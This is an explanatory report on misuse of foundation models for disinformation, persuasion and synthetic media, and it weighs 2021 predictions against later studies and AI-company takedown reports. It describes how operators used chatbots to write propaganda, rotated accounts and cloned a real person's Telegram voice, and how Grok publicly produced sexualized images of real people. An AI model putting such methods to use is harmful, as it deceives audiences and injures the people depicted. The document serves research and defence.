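# Misuse of foundation models for disinformation and synthetic media

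## What did the 2021 report predict about quality, cost and personalization, and was it right?

*Reflections on Foundation Models* (2021), a post from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), defines a foundation model as an AI model trained on broad data at large scale that people can adapt to many tasks. The most familiar kinds are large language models, which write text, and image generators. Synthetic media is text, images, audio or video that a model has made or altered, and a deepfake is synthetic media that shows a real person saying or doing something they did not say or do.

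Disinformation is false or misleading content spread to deceive people. An influence operation is a coordinated effort to sway an audience while hiding who is behind it, as when a government runs social media accounts that appear to belong to ordinary citizens of another country. Both existed before AI, and how foundation models change them is an open question.

In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, the Stanford center published *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, a book-length survey by Rishi Bommasani and 113 co-authors. Antoine Bosselut, Shelby Grossman and Ben Newman wrote its four pages on misuse. They defined misuse as using a model for what it was built to do, such as generating language, but with the intention of harming a population or a person. Misuse therefore differs from bias, which can make a model treat people unfairly without anyone intending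 it, and from attacks that exploit a flaw the developers left by accident. A propagandist who asks a chatbot for a news article exploits no such flaw, so developers can't prevent this by patching a bug.

Bosselut, Grossman and Newman used two examples, manipulative political content and the harassment of individuals, and made predictions about quality, cost and personalization.

- **Quality.** A state that wants to deceive a foreign public needs writers who sound native. Hiring them in the target country is a security risk, because each one may work out who is paying. Models would write text often indistinguishable from a person's, in many languages, and remove the need to hire. For harassment the precedent was Rana Ayyub, an Indian investigative journalist who left public life for months after somebody put her face into a pornographic video.
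- **Cost.** One Russian operation against Americans had a budget of $12.2 million in 2017, and a later one paid American freelancers $75 to $200 an article. A few editors correcting a model's drafts would be cheaper than a staff of writers, and convincing fake video would no longer take hours of a skilled editor's time.
- **Personalization.** Russian posts in 2016 pushed the idea that the US should get out of Syria. For Black Lives Matter activists, the writers said that the country should attend to Black Americans instead; they repackaged the same narratives for Texas secessionists. Models would make such tailoring cheap, down to a single victim of extortion.

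The second half of their section bets that the same models will also be powerful detectors of harmful content.

### Cost

The cost prediction is the easiest to put into numbers. In an invented example, a worker earning $10 an hour can either write 5 posts in that hour or review 20 drafted by a model. Each post the worker writes costs $2. If generating drafts is nearly free, each reviewed draft costs $0.50, and each usable post costs $0.50 divided by the share of drafts that are usable. That comes to $1 if half the drafts are usable and $2 if a quarter are, so the model saves money only if more than 25% of its drafts are usable.

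Musser (2023), in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, gives the general form. Let *w* be the hourly wage, *L* the posts a person writes in an hour, *α* how many times faster reviewing is than writing, *p* the usable share, and *IC* the cost of generating one draft. Pairing a human with a model is cheaper when

(w / αL + IC) / p < w / L

Because *IC* is tiny compared with wages, this roughly means that *α* must exceed 1/*p*. In the invented example, *α* is 4, so *p* must exceed about 25%.

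Musser took real values from job advertisements and press reports about Russian troll operations, which gave wages of $1.41 to $9.53 an hour and output of 5 to 25 posts an hour. At those rates, a post written by a person costs 44 cents on average. The value of *α* is much less certain, and Musser let it range from 2 to 10, based on studies of programmers using code-completion tools. The resulting break-even point averages 25%, with a 95% interval from 12% to 51%, and nearly all of that width comes from *α*. (The average matches the invented example by coincidence.) With a model whose drafts are usable three times in four, a propagandist saves about two thirds of the writing cost. Over a campaign of ten million posts, that is about $3 million, with a very wide interval from $430,000 to $9.4 million.

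So the report was right that models would cut costs, and a model doesn't have to be very good to do so. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, was probably good enough already. In an experiment described below, 16 of its 18 unedited articles made the point the researchers had asked for. The size of the saving is less clear. Writing is only one expense of an influence operation, and Musser notes that it may cost less than maintaining a network of fake accounts. The $12.2 million in the 2021 prediction was the budget of a whole operation, and a model can reduce only the part spent on content. The freelancers are stronger evidence for the prediction. They cost hundreds of times more per piece than a Russian comment-writer, partly because articles are longer than comments and partly because the freelancers were paid for native English.

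### Quality

Grossman and other researchers tested almost at once whether a model could supply that native English. In December 2021, Goldstein, Chao and colleagues surveyed 8,221 US adults for *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (2024). They took six articles from real covert campaigns, probably Iranian or Russian, and had GPT-3 write three new articles on each topic. The prompt included a sentence or two from the original and three unrelated propaganda articles as style examples. Respondents then said whether they agreed with the article's main claim, for example that Saudi Arabia had promised to help pay for the US border wall.

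Among people who had read nothing on the topic, 24.4% agreed, compared with 47.4% of those who read the real propaganda and 43.5% of those who read GPT-3's versions. Excluding the two GPT-3 articles that did not make the intended point raised GPT-3's figure to 45.6%, which was no longer significantly different from the figure for the real propaganda. When a fluent English speaker edited the prompt and the researchers counted only the best of three outputs on each topic, GPT-3's figure reached 52.7%.

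That last number overstates the model's performance. The "best" article was the one that scored highest in the survey itself, so some of its lead is luck, and a propagandist without several thousand respondents would have to guess which article was best. The human benchmark was also weak, since only 38.7% of readers found the original propaganda trustworthy. Still, a model that is now long obsolete, working from a crude prompt, roughly matched what states were publishing. Its articles did at least as well as the originals on whether the author seemed to be a native speaker.

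Later experiments moved from articles to conversation, which the 2021 misuse section hardly covered. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with one of 19 models. They measured opinion on a 100-point scale, against a control group that had no persuasive conversation. A chat with GPT-4o moved people 41% more than a 200-word message by the same model; for GPT-4.5 the difference was 52%. Of eight rhetorical strategies, telling the model to supply facts and evidence worked best, shifting opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the model was simply told to be persuasive.

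The models' claims were often wrong. Under the information prompt, 62% of the claims from the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts. But inaccuracy does not seem to explain why the models were persuasive. When the researchers told a model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive.

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) replicated part of this in the US, with 19,145 participants and seven newer models. In the first experiment, a chatbot raised support for in-state college tuition for illegal immigrants by 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video. On the minimum wage, the chatbots had an effect of 13.6 points, compared with 5.9 for an advertisement, an estimate taken from an earlier study and statistically adjusted to the new sample.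 The videos lasted 30 to 60 seconds and the typical chat lasted seven turns, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the medium from the effect of time spent. The advantage of the information prompt did not generally replicate. It helped three of the models slightly but cut GPT-4.1's effect from 17.1 points to 12.7.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran the hardest test so far, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. They compared models with ordinary online workers, professional canvassers and elite debaters (four of them world champions), and offered the human participants prizes of up to £1,000. Across 18,978 text conversations, the models were more persuasive than the workers by 8.2 points, the canvassers by 5.9 and the debaters by 4.6. The debaters did not catch up even after eight hours of coaching with access to the AI that had beaten them.

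Limiting the AI to human message length and speed closed its gap with the coached debaters entirely. The debaters wrote about 54 words a message and took a minute and a half over each, while the unrestricted AI wrote 294 words in under a second. Under the limits, the AI's checkable claims fell from about 37 a conversation to about 12, and participants rated it as more human.

Bosselut, Grossman and Newman expected danger from text that passes for a person's, but the measured advantage over experts comes from producing text faster than any person can. A covert account posing as a housewife in Ohio would give itself away if it sent 300 words in a second. If it slowed down to avoid this, it would be only as persuasive as a champion debater. That is still worrying, since no troll farm could hire champion debaters by the thousand, but it is a smaller effect than the headline result.

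### Personalization

The evidence on personalization is split, and on the whole it is weaker than the prediction suggested. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues tried three ways of giving models information about the person they were talking to, from adding the person's stated views to the prompt to training on nine pieces of demographic and political data. No method gained more than 1 point, and the average gain was 0.43. Asking the models for facts produced a gain five times that average.

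Two other studies, one of them by two of the same researchers, found no clear gain from personalization. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, had GPT-4 write messages using participants' data. The messages were persuasive, but those tailored to the individual reader did not differ significantly from generic ones. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found much the same for customized messages on controversial US issues.

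Other studies found an advantage for personalization. Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, reported that messages ChatGPT had matched to people's psychological profiles had significantly more influence than unmatched ones, across seven small studies with 1,788 participants. Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, matched political ads to one personality trait, openness to experience, and people rated the matching ads as more persuasive. The effect was less than half as large with ads rewritten by ChatGPT as with real Facebook ads, and with GPT-3 it narrowly missed significance. Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025), in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, found that pop-up warnings did not remove the benefit.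 *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) recounts in a review of this literature that GPT-4 beat human debaters when it had demographic information about its opponent.

Part of the disagreement may come from what each team measured. Simchon and colleagues measured how persuasive an ad seemed, not whether it changed anyone's mind. They also matched ads to personality, whereas the null result from Hackenburg and Margetts concerns demographic attributes. Neither side considers the question settled, and Hackenburg and Margetts agreed in their *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024) that their result does not show that AI personalization cannot work. But the large samples suggest that any gain in political persuasion is small.

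None of these experiments quite tests the 2021 prediction, though. Bosselut, Grossman and Newman claimed that tailoring would become cheap, which it has, but they did not say how much it would add to a message's effect. Their Syria example involves finding a grievance that a particular community already holds, which is different from adjusting an ad to a reader's age or openness. Persuasion experiments also don't apply to harassment, since a fake sexual image of a particular woman harms her because it depicts her.

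### One site before and after

Laboratory results don't settle what an actual propagandist gains. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) studied a rare natural experiment at DC Weekly, a fake American news site belonging to a Russian influence operation. Until September 20, 2023, the site copied articles from outlets such as The Gateway Pundit and RT, changing little but the name. From that day it used OpenAI's GPT-3 to reword and slant stories. The researchers could date the switch because its operators carelessly published some of the model's notes, including one about an article's cynical tone toward NATO and US politicians.

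Daily output rose to 2.4 times its earlier level. The baseline is a busier period before the switch, because the site slowed down in the final two months and measuring from those would have exaggerated the increase. The mix of topics also widened. The researchers measured it by entropy, which is higher when an article's content is spread more evenly over a set of topics, and the average rose about 55%, from 0.29 to 0.45. Since they scored each article separately and then averaged, the increase shows more directly that individual articles mixed topics than that the site as a whole became more varied. In a separate test, 880 Americans read articles about the war in Ukraine from before or after the switch. Both sets moved readers toward the article's claim, with no significant difference between them, and readers found the site equally credible.

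The operators changed their sources and their method at the same time, and Wack and colleagues cannot rule out other changes inside the operation. DC Weekly had been plagiarizing, which cost very little, so the model did not replace paid writers. Instead, it let the site take a story from anywhere, including Fox News or Russian-language state media, and give it the slant it wanted in words that no longer matched the source. The finding that the articles were "no less persuasive than before" compares them with articles that human partisans had written for real American readers.

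### From a paid participant to a voter

Every effect size above comes from people researchers paid to read or chat. They saw the whole message, usually without hearing a counterargument, and gave their opinion minutes later. A voter has to come across the message, give it some attention, and still hold the opinion on election day.

To measure whether the persuasion lasted, Hackenburg and colleagues went back in September 2026 to the participants from their experiment comparing AI with expert human persuaders, five to ten months after most of the conversations. Among the 2,782 who answered again about their political opinions, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to a statistically undetectable 0.4. In a separate experiment, the AI had increased charitable giving far more than canvassers did, but its effect was also undetectable after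 about four and a half months.

Attention is probably the tighter limit. The median conversation in those political experiments lasted 14 minutes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an operation contacts a million voters and 1% stay that long. A lasting shift of 1.9 points among those 10,000 people would be an average shift of 0.019 points across the million. Doubling the model's persuasiveness would help less than getting 3% to stay. Hackenburg and colleagues likewise argue that the number of people who see a message varies far more than its persuasiveness.

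This limit does not apply to whoever controls a general-purpose chatbot, because hundreds of millions of people already talk to such chatbots every week, some of them about politics. A covert operator with a network of fake accounts still has to draw people into conversation.

### Marginal risk and the release of models

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues raised a more general objection in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). They argued that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision, should be assessed by their marginal risk, meaning the harm they add beyond what existing tools already allow. A model's ability to write propaganda is not evidence of added harm if people could already write it and the hard part was always getting it in front of readers.

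The objection holds up well for static articles. GPT-3's articles were roughly as persuasive as existing propaganda, and DC Weekly's rewritten stories persuaded about as well as its stolen ones. AI changes the volume, slant and cost of such articles, with a cost difference of a few million dollars. The objection is weaker for conversation, because in practice nobody would argue with ten thousand people at once without AI. An AI that can do so still has to get those people's attention.

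Bommasani and colleagues had made a related argument in the ethics chapter of the 2021 report. They reasoned that actors capable of large disinformation campaigns could probably build a comparable model themselves if nobody released one, so misuse by these actors should not weigh heavily in a decision on release. The decision should instead depend on the harm from people who can use a model but could not build one, and they judged that the benefits of release outweigh that harm.

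Evidence since then suggests that states may be able to build such models but have little reason to. In Musser's scenario, training a model from scratch for $4.6 million costs less overall than fine-tuning an existing open one for $600 only if the propagandist needs more than about 410 million posts. The largest national totals in Twitter's public data on state-linked campaigns, for Serbia and Saudi Arabia, were around 17 million each. The state-backed DC Weekly operation used OpenAI's product. So what developers make available does affect what well-resourced propagandists use, contrary to the 2021 argument. The argument's conclusion may still hold for a different reason, since saving a few million dollars is unlikely to decide whether a government runs a campaign.

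Smaller actors have gained more than the 2021 chapter predicted. Hackenburg and colleagues took Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model small enough to run on a laptop, and added a second model trained to pick the most persuasive of a dozen candidate replies. Its persuasive effect rose from about 6 points to about 9, matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Training the second model took 56,283 recorded conversations, which is an obstacle for an amateur but not for a firm that sells disinformation.

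Open models also make the controls on closed models less effective. Musser estimated how much a developer could raise a propagandist's costs by detecting misuse and shutting down accounts. Over ten million posts, ideal monitoring could add as much as about $3.5 million if the only alternative is writing by hand. If the propagandist can switch to an open model that performs 90% as well, and both models produce usable drafts more than half the time, the added cost drops below $250,000.

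## How have models actually been misused, and with what effect?

The most detailed evidence on how successful real propagandists are comes from AI companies. A company can read what a propagandist typed into its chatbot and then search the internet for the result, but only if the propagandist used that company's product.

OpenAI and Anthropic grade these cases on the Breakout Scale, which the researcher Ben Nimmo published through the Brookings Institution in 2020, before joining OpenAI. It has six categories:

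1. The posts stay in one community on one platform.
2. They appear on several platforms without reaching real communities, or reach real communities on only one.
3. They reach real communities on several platforms.
4. The story gets beyond social media, into the press or onto the air.
5. A politician or celebrity takes it up.
6. It leads to a change of policy or another concrete response, or carries a call to violence.

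The scale measures how far a story spread, not how many people believed it, and one politician's remark can raise an operation from 4 to 5.

### Stop News

Most operations rank near the bottom. Stop News, a Russian campaign apparently run by a marketing company, praised Russia's role in Africa in French and attacked Ukraine in English. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) describes the campaign's most elaborate production process. The operators had ChatGPT write a video script in Russian, split it into two-sentence pieces, and asked for a prompt for each piece to use in another company's video generator. ChatGPT then translated the whole script into French. One caption confused *ces* with *ses*, a mistake not in ChatGPT's translation, so probably nobody who knew French checked the finished video.

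The results were poor. In August 2025 the main X account had 172 followers, and none of its posts had more than four retweets. The TikTok channel averaged 105 likes a video. The YouTube channel averaged 5,100 views, but OpenAI found no sign that anyone had shared the videos or that the media had cited them.

OpenAI first put Stop News in category 3 because several British websites seemed to have agreed to carry its material. VIGINUM, the French agency that tracks foreign digital interference, and other researchers then showed that the partnerships were probably fictional. The operators had exploited technical flaws to add content without the sites' knowledge, and OpenAI lowered the rating to category 2.

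### Dark Clark and Bogus Bylines

On October 8, 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* disclosed two operations that were much more successful. OpenAI rated a Russian operation (which it called Dark Clark) 5 out of 6 and an Iranian one (Bogus Bylines) 4 out of 6. *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (Johnson, 2026) reported that OpenAI had never before disclosed a campaign it considered high-impact.

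Dark Clark worked across Latin America, mostly to damage Ukraine's reputation and partly to influence politics in countries such as Argentina and Bolivia. Its operators used ChatGPT mainly for office work. They had it write reports to an unidentified superior, some of which discussed wages, hiring and firing. In most cases, OpenAI did not see its models produce campaign content, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). The content they did produce included fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings (Antoniuk, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, 2026).

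People did the most laborious part of the operation. Under the invented name Mia Clark, the operators ran the Social Research Center, supposedly a research platform on India's relations with Latin America. Lautman (2026), in *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network*, recounts that they hired researchers, paid their salaries and directed their work. The researchers apparently didn't know their employers were Russian. The center published more than 60 articles, many of them original research. By contrast, the International Burke Institute, a fake Israeli think tank that OpenAI had exposed in August, published copied research and put real researchers' names on articles they hadn't written.

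Several of Dark Clark's fabrications drew a public response:

- **Ecuador.** A TikTok video claimed that the government was using shell companies to recruit citizens to fight for Ukraine, and the fact-checkers at Lupa Media reported in March that this was false. The operators also spread a fake recording of Ukraine's consul insulting Ecuadorians.
- **Bolivia.** During protests in May, they released a fake recording of an employee of the state water company. The voice claimed that the government was about to declare a state of emergency and cut off water to La Paz, and the government issued a denial.
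- **Peru.** Posing as Lima's education authority, they emailed schools and told them to hold events about Ukraine featuring Stepan Bandera, a wartime nationalist whose movement killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet reported that at least one school did. After a Polish news report on the event, a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested banning Bandera's supporters from entering the country.

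Dark Clark got its rating of 5 because of the Peruvian hoax. ChatGPT may have helped with the Spanish, but the hoax needed only a false email address and schools that cooperated. The operators' account of their success is unreliable because they also took credit for events they had nothing to do with, but OpenAI did confirm that the Peruvian and Polish articles existed.

### How much of the effect came from AI?

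OpenAI concluded that the two operations "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age", with AI making some of the work easier. That seems right for the Russians. In NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, called the Russians' use of AI a shortcut and said it helped to get them caught.

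The Iranians gained more. They invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to polish long English articles about the US-Iran war and to write pitches to editors. Between July 2025 and October 2026, about a dozen outlets published or syndicated almost 100 of these articles. Middle East Monitor alone ran at least 21. Linvill thought that an Iranian operation would have struggled much more to write such authentic prose a few years earlier. This is close to what the 2021 report predicted about quality, since a model did the job of a hired native writer. Not every placement is evidence of good writing, though, because the American site Daily Kos publishes posts in its community section without reviewing them first.

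The same operators also had ChatGPT write batches of social media comments, which got few likes, views or replies. OpenAI rated the commenting 2 and the articles 4. The operators and the model were the same, so the difference must come mostly from where the text appeared. Part of it comes from the scale, on which almost anything that gets into the press rates a 4, and the articles often drew few comments. But one of the outlets had nearly 2 million Facebook followers, far more than any fake account in these cases attracted.

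OpenAI has found that, among the 30 covert operations it has exposed in two and a half years, those that got into real media usually reached further than those that relied on fake accounts. When OpenAI published its first cases, Nimmo said in KQED's *OpenAI thwarts influence operations by Russia, China and Israel* that AI gives propagandists more volume and better translations but doesn't solve their main problem, distribution.

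### Scale without an audience

Models have certainly produced content in large volumes. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) traces about 70 fake local news sites to LKM Company, a French advertising agency that apparently slanted their coverage to suit paying clients. The agency's software used Claude, Anthropic's model, to write articles to a fixed format and length, and sometimes to rewrite one story in opposite political directions for different readers. The sites published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, and more than 250 fake accounts promoted them. Software now routinely does this kind of repackaging, which the 2021 report illustrated with the Russian posts about Syria. Yet most of the articles Anthropic checked drew little response, and it gave the network a rating of 2.

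One person in Gaibandha, a district of Bangladesh, ran a still smaller operation promoting the ousted Awami League party to rural supporters with limited literacy. The operator used a program named "fake_news_3.py" to request 15 headlines, three invented stories and 15 image prompts at a time from Claude, and a second script to schedule the resulting videos on YouTube. The operator rotated through 29 Claude accounts and produced at least 1,500 headlines and 300 stories. Anthropic found matching videos on various channels and rated the operation 3, but it found no evidence of a wider audience.

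Chinese operators have also used models to reduce the labour of running accounts. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes one campaign probably run by staff at a private company working for provincial governments. They asked ChatGPT for comments blaming data centers for high electricity bills, and for code to automate logins and manage interactions across several platforms. Another Chinese network, which attacked US tariffs and technology policy, was rated 1. OpenAI has a commercial interest in presenting opposition to data centers as foreign, but it saw no meaningful spread, a finding that goes against that interest.

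Of its nine cases, Anthropic gave the highest rating, a 4, to an operation that already had an audience. A Russian-speaking operator in the Central African Republic used Claude to write material for Radio Lengo Songo, an FM station that Russia's Wagner Group created in 2017. Claude also drafted employment contracts requiring loyalty to the country's president and to Russia, and recommended which staff to keep after the operator scored their articles.

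People working for media of the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exiled opposition group, cloned a real activist's Telegram account, had Claude read about 8,400 of his posts to copy his style, and used it to hold live political conversations with his contacts. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts didn't realize they weren't talking to him. The operators also profiled people inside Iran by city, occupation, politics and arrest history. Anthropic rated the operation 2 on the Breakout Scale, but the scale is a poor measure here because private conversations aren't meant to spread. Someone who believes they are talking to a friend may well listen as long and as attentively as the paid participants in the persuasion studies.

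### Elections and war

Simon and Altay (2025) argue in *Don’t Panic (Yet)* that AI's influence on the results of the 2024 elections was overestimated and that traditional sources of influence mattered more, though many commentators had expected AI to flood the elections with falsehoods. They explain why in an excerpt from the paper, the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and elections*. Mass persuasion and reaching the intended audience are both hard, they argue, and targeting messages with AI adds little, which fits the experimental evidence. Tech Policy Press' *The AI Election Panic* cites the Alan Turing Institute, which similarly found no significant evidence that AI had changed results.

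The best reply to the claim that fakes had no effect on elections is that nobody was well placed to see one. Brookings' *When it comes to understanding AI's impact on elections* points out that researchers were losing access to social media data just as generative AI arrived. If a fake kept a few thousand people from voting, that would be very hard to detect in the results. A fake can do this without changing anyone's political opinion. Up to 20,000 voters in New Hampshire received a call that imitated President Biden's voice and discouraged them from voting. Brookings' *The impact of generative AI in a global election year* warns of this kind of last-minute attempt to deter voters. Small effects may well have gone unnoticed, but this possibility is not evidence that there were large ones.

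Covert efforts to influence elections continued after 2024. A former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, a Russian state outlet, used Claude to prepare articles and spread fabricated claims about Moldova's president before the parliamentary vote of September 2025. Anthropic could match one of the resulting Telegram posts exactly, which had about 2,000 views.

American parties have begun to use deepfakes openly. In October 2025, ahead of the 2026 midterms, the Republicans' Senate campaign committee released a video of Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, welcoming the political effects of a government shutdown. Schumer had said the words to a reporter, but the footage was synthetic, as a small label disclosed. Because of the label, the video is hard to class as covert disinformation, but a viewer who misses it gets a false impression of how Schumer looked and sounded when he said those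 words.

Fake war footage attracts viewers more easily because people are already looking for images of the fighting. The conflict between Israel and Iran in June 2025 produced many AI-generated clips, and BBC Verify found that the three most popular fake videos had more than 100 million views combined. View counts don't show how many people watched the videos, let alone believed them, but Stop News got far fewer views. In the 2026 war, Iranian state-aligned operators using Claude instead tried to make false claims credible by attributing them to American research institutes such as RAND and Brookings.

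### Sexual images of real people

Harassment can do serious harm even if only a handful of classmates or colleagues see the fake, and a blackmailer may need to show it only to the victim. The objection that AI doesn't solve distribution therefore matters little here. Viewers don't have to be deceived, either. The fake video of Rana Ayyub, the journalist in the 2021 report's example, could humiliate her even among people who knew it was fake. Abusers used to be held back by the skill and time it took to make a convincing fake, and models have removed most of that barrier.

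Around the start of 2026, users of X asked Grok, the chatbot built by Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress women in photographs, and Grok posted the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, took a random sample of 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok produced on X over 11 days. From the sample, it estimated that about 3 million of the images were sexualized, including some 23,000 that appeared to show children.

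The center's definition of "sexualized" included people in swimwear or underwear. Its researchers did not examine the prompts, so they could not tell how many images altered a real person's photograph without consent. If 1 percent did, a share invented here for illustration, that would be 30,000 images in under two weeks.

Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and the British regulator Ofcom and the European Commission opened investigations. X first restricted image generation to paying users, then said it would stop Grok from putting real people in revealing clothes. Open-weight models had made such images possible for years, but Grok let people make them inside a major social network, where the victims already had photographs and followers.

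The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds child sexual abuse imagery and gets it taken down, reported 3,440 AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse in 2025, up from 13 in 2024. It placed 65% of the 2025 videos in the most severe category under British law. The true total is unknown because these figures include only the videos its analysts found.

The main US response, the Take It Down Act of May 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of an identifiable person without their consent, including images made with AI. Since May 19, 2026, platforms have had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request, and the Federal Trade Commission can act against those that don't. But the law does little to stop people from making the images. For an adult victim, the 48 hours begin only after someone has published the image and the victim has found it and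 requested its removal.

### Doubt about real evidence

The 2021 misuse section did not discuss how convincing fakes would affect the credibility of real recordings. In August 2024, Donald Trump claimed that a photograph of a crowd at a Kamala Harris rally was an AI fake. Thousands of people had seen the crowd, and journalists had also photographed it (Atlantic Council, 2024). The lack of a reflection on Harris's plane, supposedly a sign of fakery, was due to the angle at which the plane was parked. Researchers call the benefit that a guilty politician gets from such doubt the "liar's dividend".

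In *The Liar's Dividend* (2024), Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno ran five experiments with more than 15,000 American adults to test whether politicians regain support by falsely dismissing real scandals as misinformation. Participants learned of real scandals, and some then saw the politician's denial. The denial won back support when the scandal was reported in text, but generally not when it was shown on video. The experiments predate the wide release of realistic video generators, so video evidence may be less effective against false denials now.

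### Propaganda written for chatbots

The Pravda network is a large group of websites that republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin Telegram channels in dozens of languages. Few people visit them, and some researchers suspect that they are meant to get their articles into the text collected for AI models. If that works, the propaganda can reach people through chatbots even if they never visit the sites.

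Two audits from 2025 disagree on how often chatbots repeat false claims from the Pravda network. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, found that ten leading chatbots repeated them 33% of the time. Maxim Alyukov, Mykola Makhortykh and colleagues, in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, tested four chatbots and found false claims in only 5% of answers and references to Pravda sites in 8%. The questions probably explain part of the difference, since NewsGuard's included leading ones and requests to write up a falsehood as news. Alyukov and colleagues found that references to the network appeared mainly on obscure subjects where a search turned up few reliable sources. If that is right, the network poses little risk to someone asking about a well-covered event, but a chatbot may repeat an invented story about a small town because no reputable outlet has written about it.

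## How well can people, software and AI companies detect misuse?

Before generative AI, investigators could often expose an influence operation with a search engine. Fake accounts used profile photos stolen from dating sites, and investigators could find the originals with a reverse image search, which looks for other copies of a picture. Fake news sites plagiarized articles, so searching for a sentence turned up the source. In Bommasani's 2021 report, Bosselut, Grossman and Newman predicted that these methods would fail more often, because a newly generated face or paragraph has no original to find. For example, a phrase search would have exposed the articles DC Weekly copied, but not the ones it rewrote.

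The three writers expected models to make up for this loss. A model that writes well should also recognize generated writing. It could learn about a new tactic from human feedback, whereas older detectors had to be retrained. It could also analyze how a post spreads as well as what it says, since false stories travel through social networks in recognizable patterns.

They also foresaw problems with detection. Every detector wrongly flags some authentic or harmless content, and they thought platforms would neglect the rare kinds of false positives. They expected an arms race between detectors and generators. Platforms might win it because few propagandists can match their budgets, but attackers could still succeed by generating new content faster than detectors adapt.

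### People

People are barely better than chance at spotting synthetic media. *Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (Diel, Lalgi and colleagues, 2024) pooled 56 papers with 86,155 participants. Accuracy averaged 55.5%, with an interval from 48.9% to 62.1%, where guessing gives 50%. People did best on audio (62%), followed by video (57%), images (53%) and text (52%), but none of these figures differed reliably from chance. Training and help from software raised accuracy to about 65%.

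Newer reviews agree. *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?* (Stockner, Convertino and colleagues, 2026) found that 13,197 participants judged still pictures of faces with 56.1% accuracy, which is above chance but of little practical use. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026) reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and 2026, and only 8 of their 34 accuracy estimates were clearly above 50%. Some of those studies had fewer than ten judges, so a failure to beat chance may only mean that the sample was small. In all three studies of voices, listeners did beat chance. Recognizing a clone of a particular person's voice may be harder. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study in which listeners mistook the clone for the real speaker 80% of the time.

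The newest video generators fool people more often than older ones, but people still detect some of their fakes. In *DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026), an estimated 118 volunteers, mostly students at technical universities, watched silent five-second clips of people speaking. They correctly identified 76.0% of the real clips and 52.6% of the fakes, for an average of 64%. Because they called only 24% of real clips fake, they were more than twice as likely to suspect a fake clip as a real one, so they did better than the paper suggests when it calls the 52.6% near chance. However, when the generator LTX 2.3 continued a video from a real first frame, they called only 25.2% of the results fake, about the same as for real clips.

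In *Synthetic Realities* (Sarfraz, Mubashar Karim and Kim, 2026), 87 participants had a similar overall accuracy of 60%. They were best at identifying clips that started from a real or generated image (79%) and worst at identifying clips made from text alone (43%), the reverse of the pattern in DF26. People's accuracy evidently depends a great deal on the generator and the scene.

All these participants knew that some of the material might be fake, whereas people scrolling through a feed usually get no such warning. In one small study that Ramos reviewed, people told beforehand that they might be chatting with an AI identified their partner correctly 85% of the time, compared with 52% for people who weren't warned.

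### How text detectors work

A statistical detector runs a text through a language model and averages the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gives each word. For example, the model gives "much" a high probability after "thank you very". Generated text tends to consist of likely words, while people choose surprising ones more often, so a high average suggests that AI wrote the text. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) describes this as the simplest method. It needs no labelled examples, but human writing full of stock phrases will also score high.

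A trained classifier is a neural network that learns from many texts labelled as human-written or AI-generated. The best-known commercial ones are GPTZero and Pangram. Pangram's developers pair each human text with a very similar AI-generated one, so that the classifier has to learn differences in writing rather than subject. These classifiers don't depend on a watermark, which is a hidden signal deliberately added to a model's output.

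Both methods face a mathematical limit, which Sadasivan and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, proved for any detector:

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen AI text a higher "AI" score than a randomly chosen human text, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. TV, the total variation distance, measures how different the two kinds of text are. It is the largest gap, over all sets of possible texts, between the probability that the model produces a text in the set and the probability that a person does. TV is 0 if the model and people are equally likely to produce any given text, and 1 if they never produce the same text.

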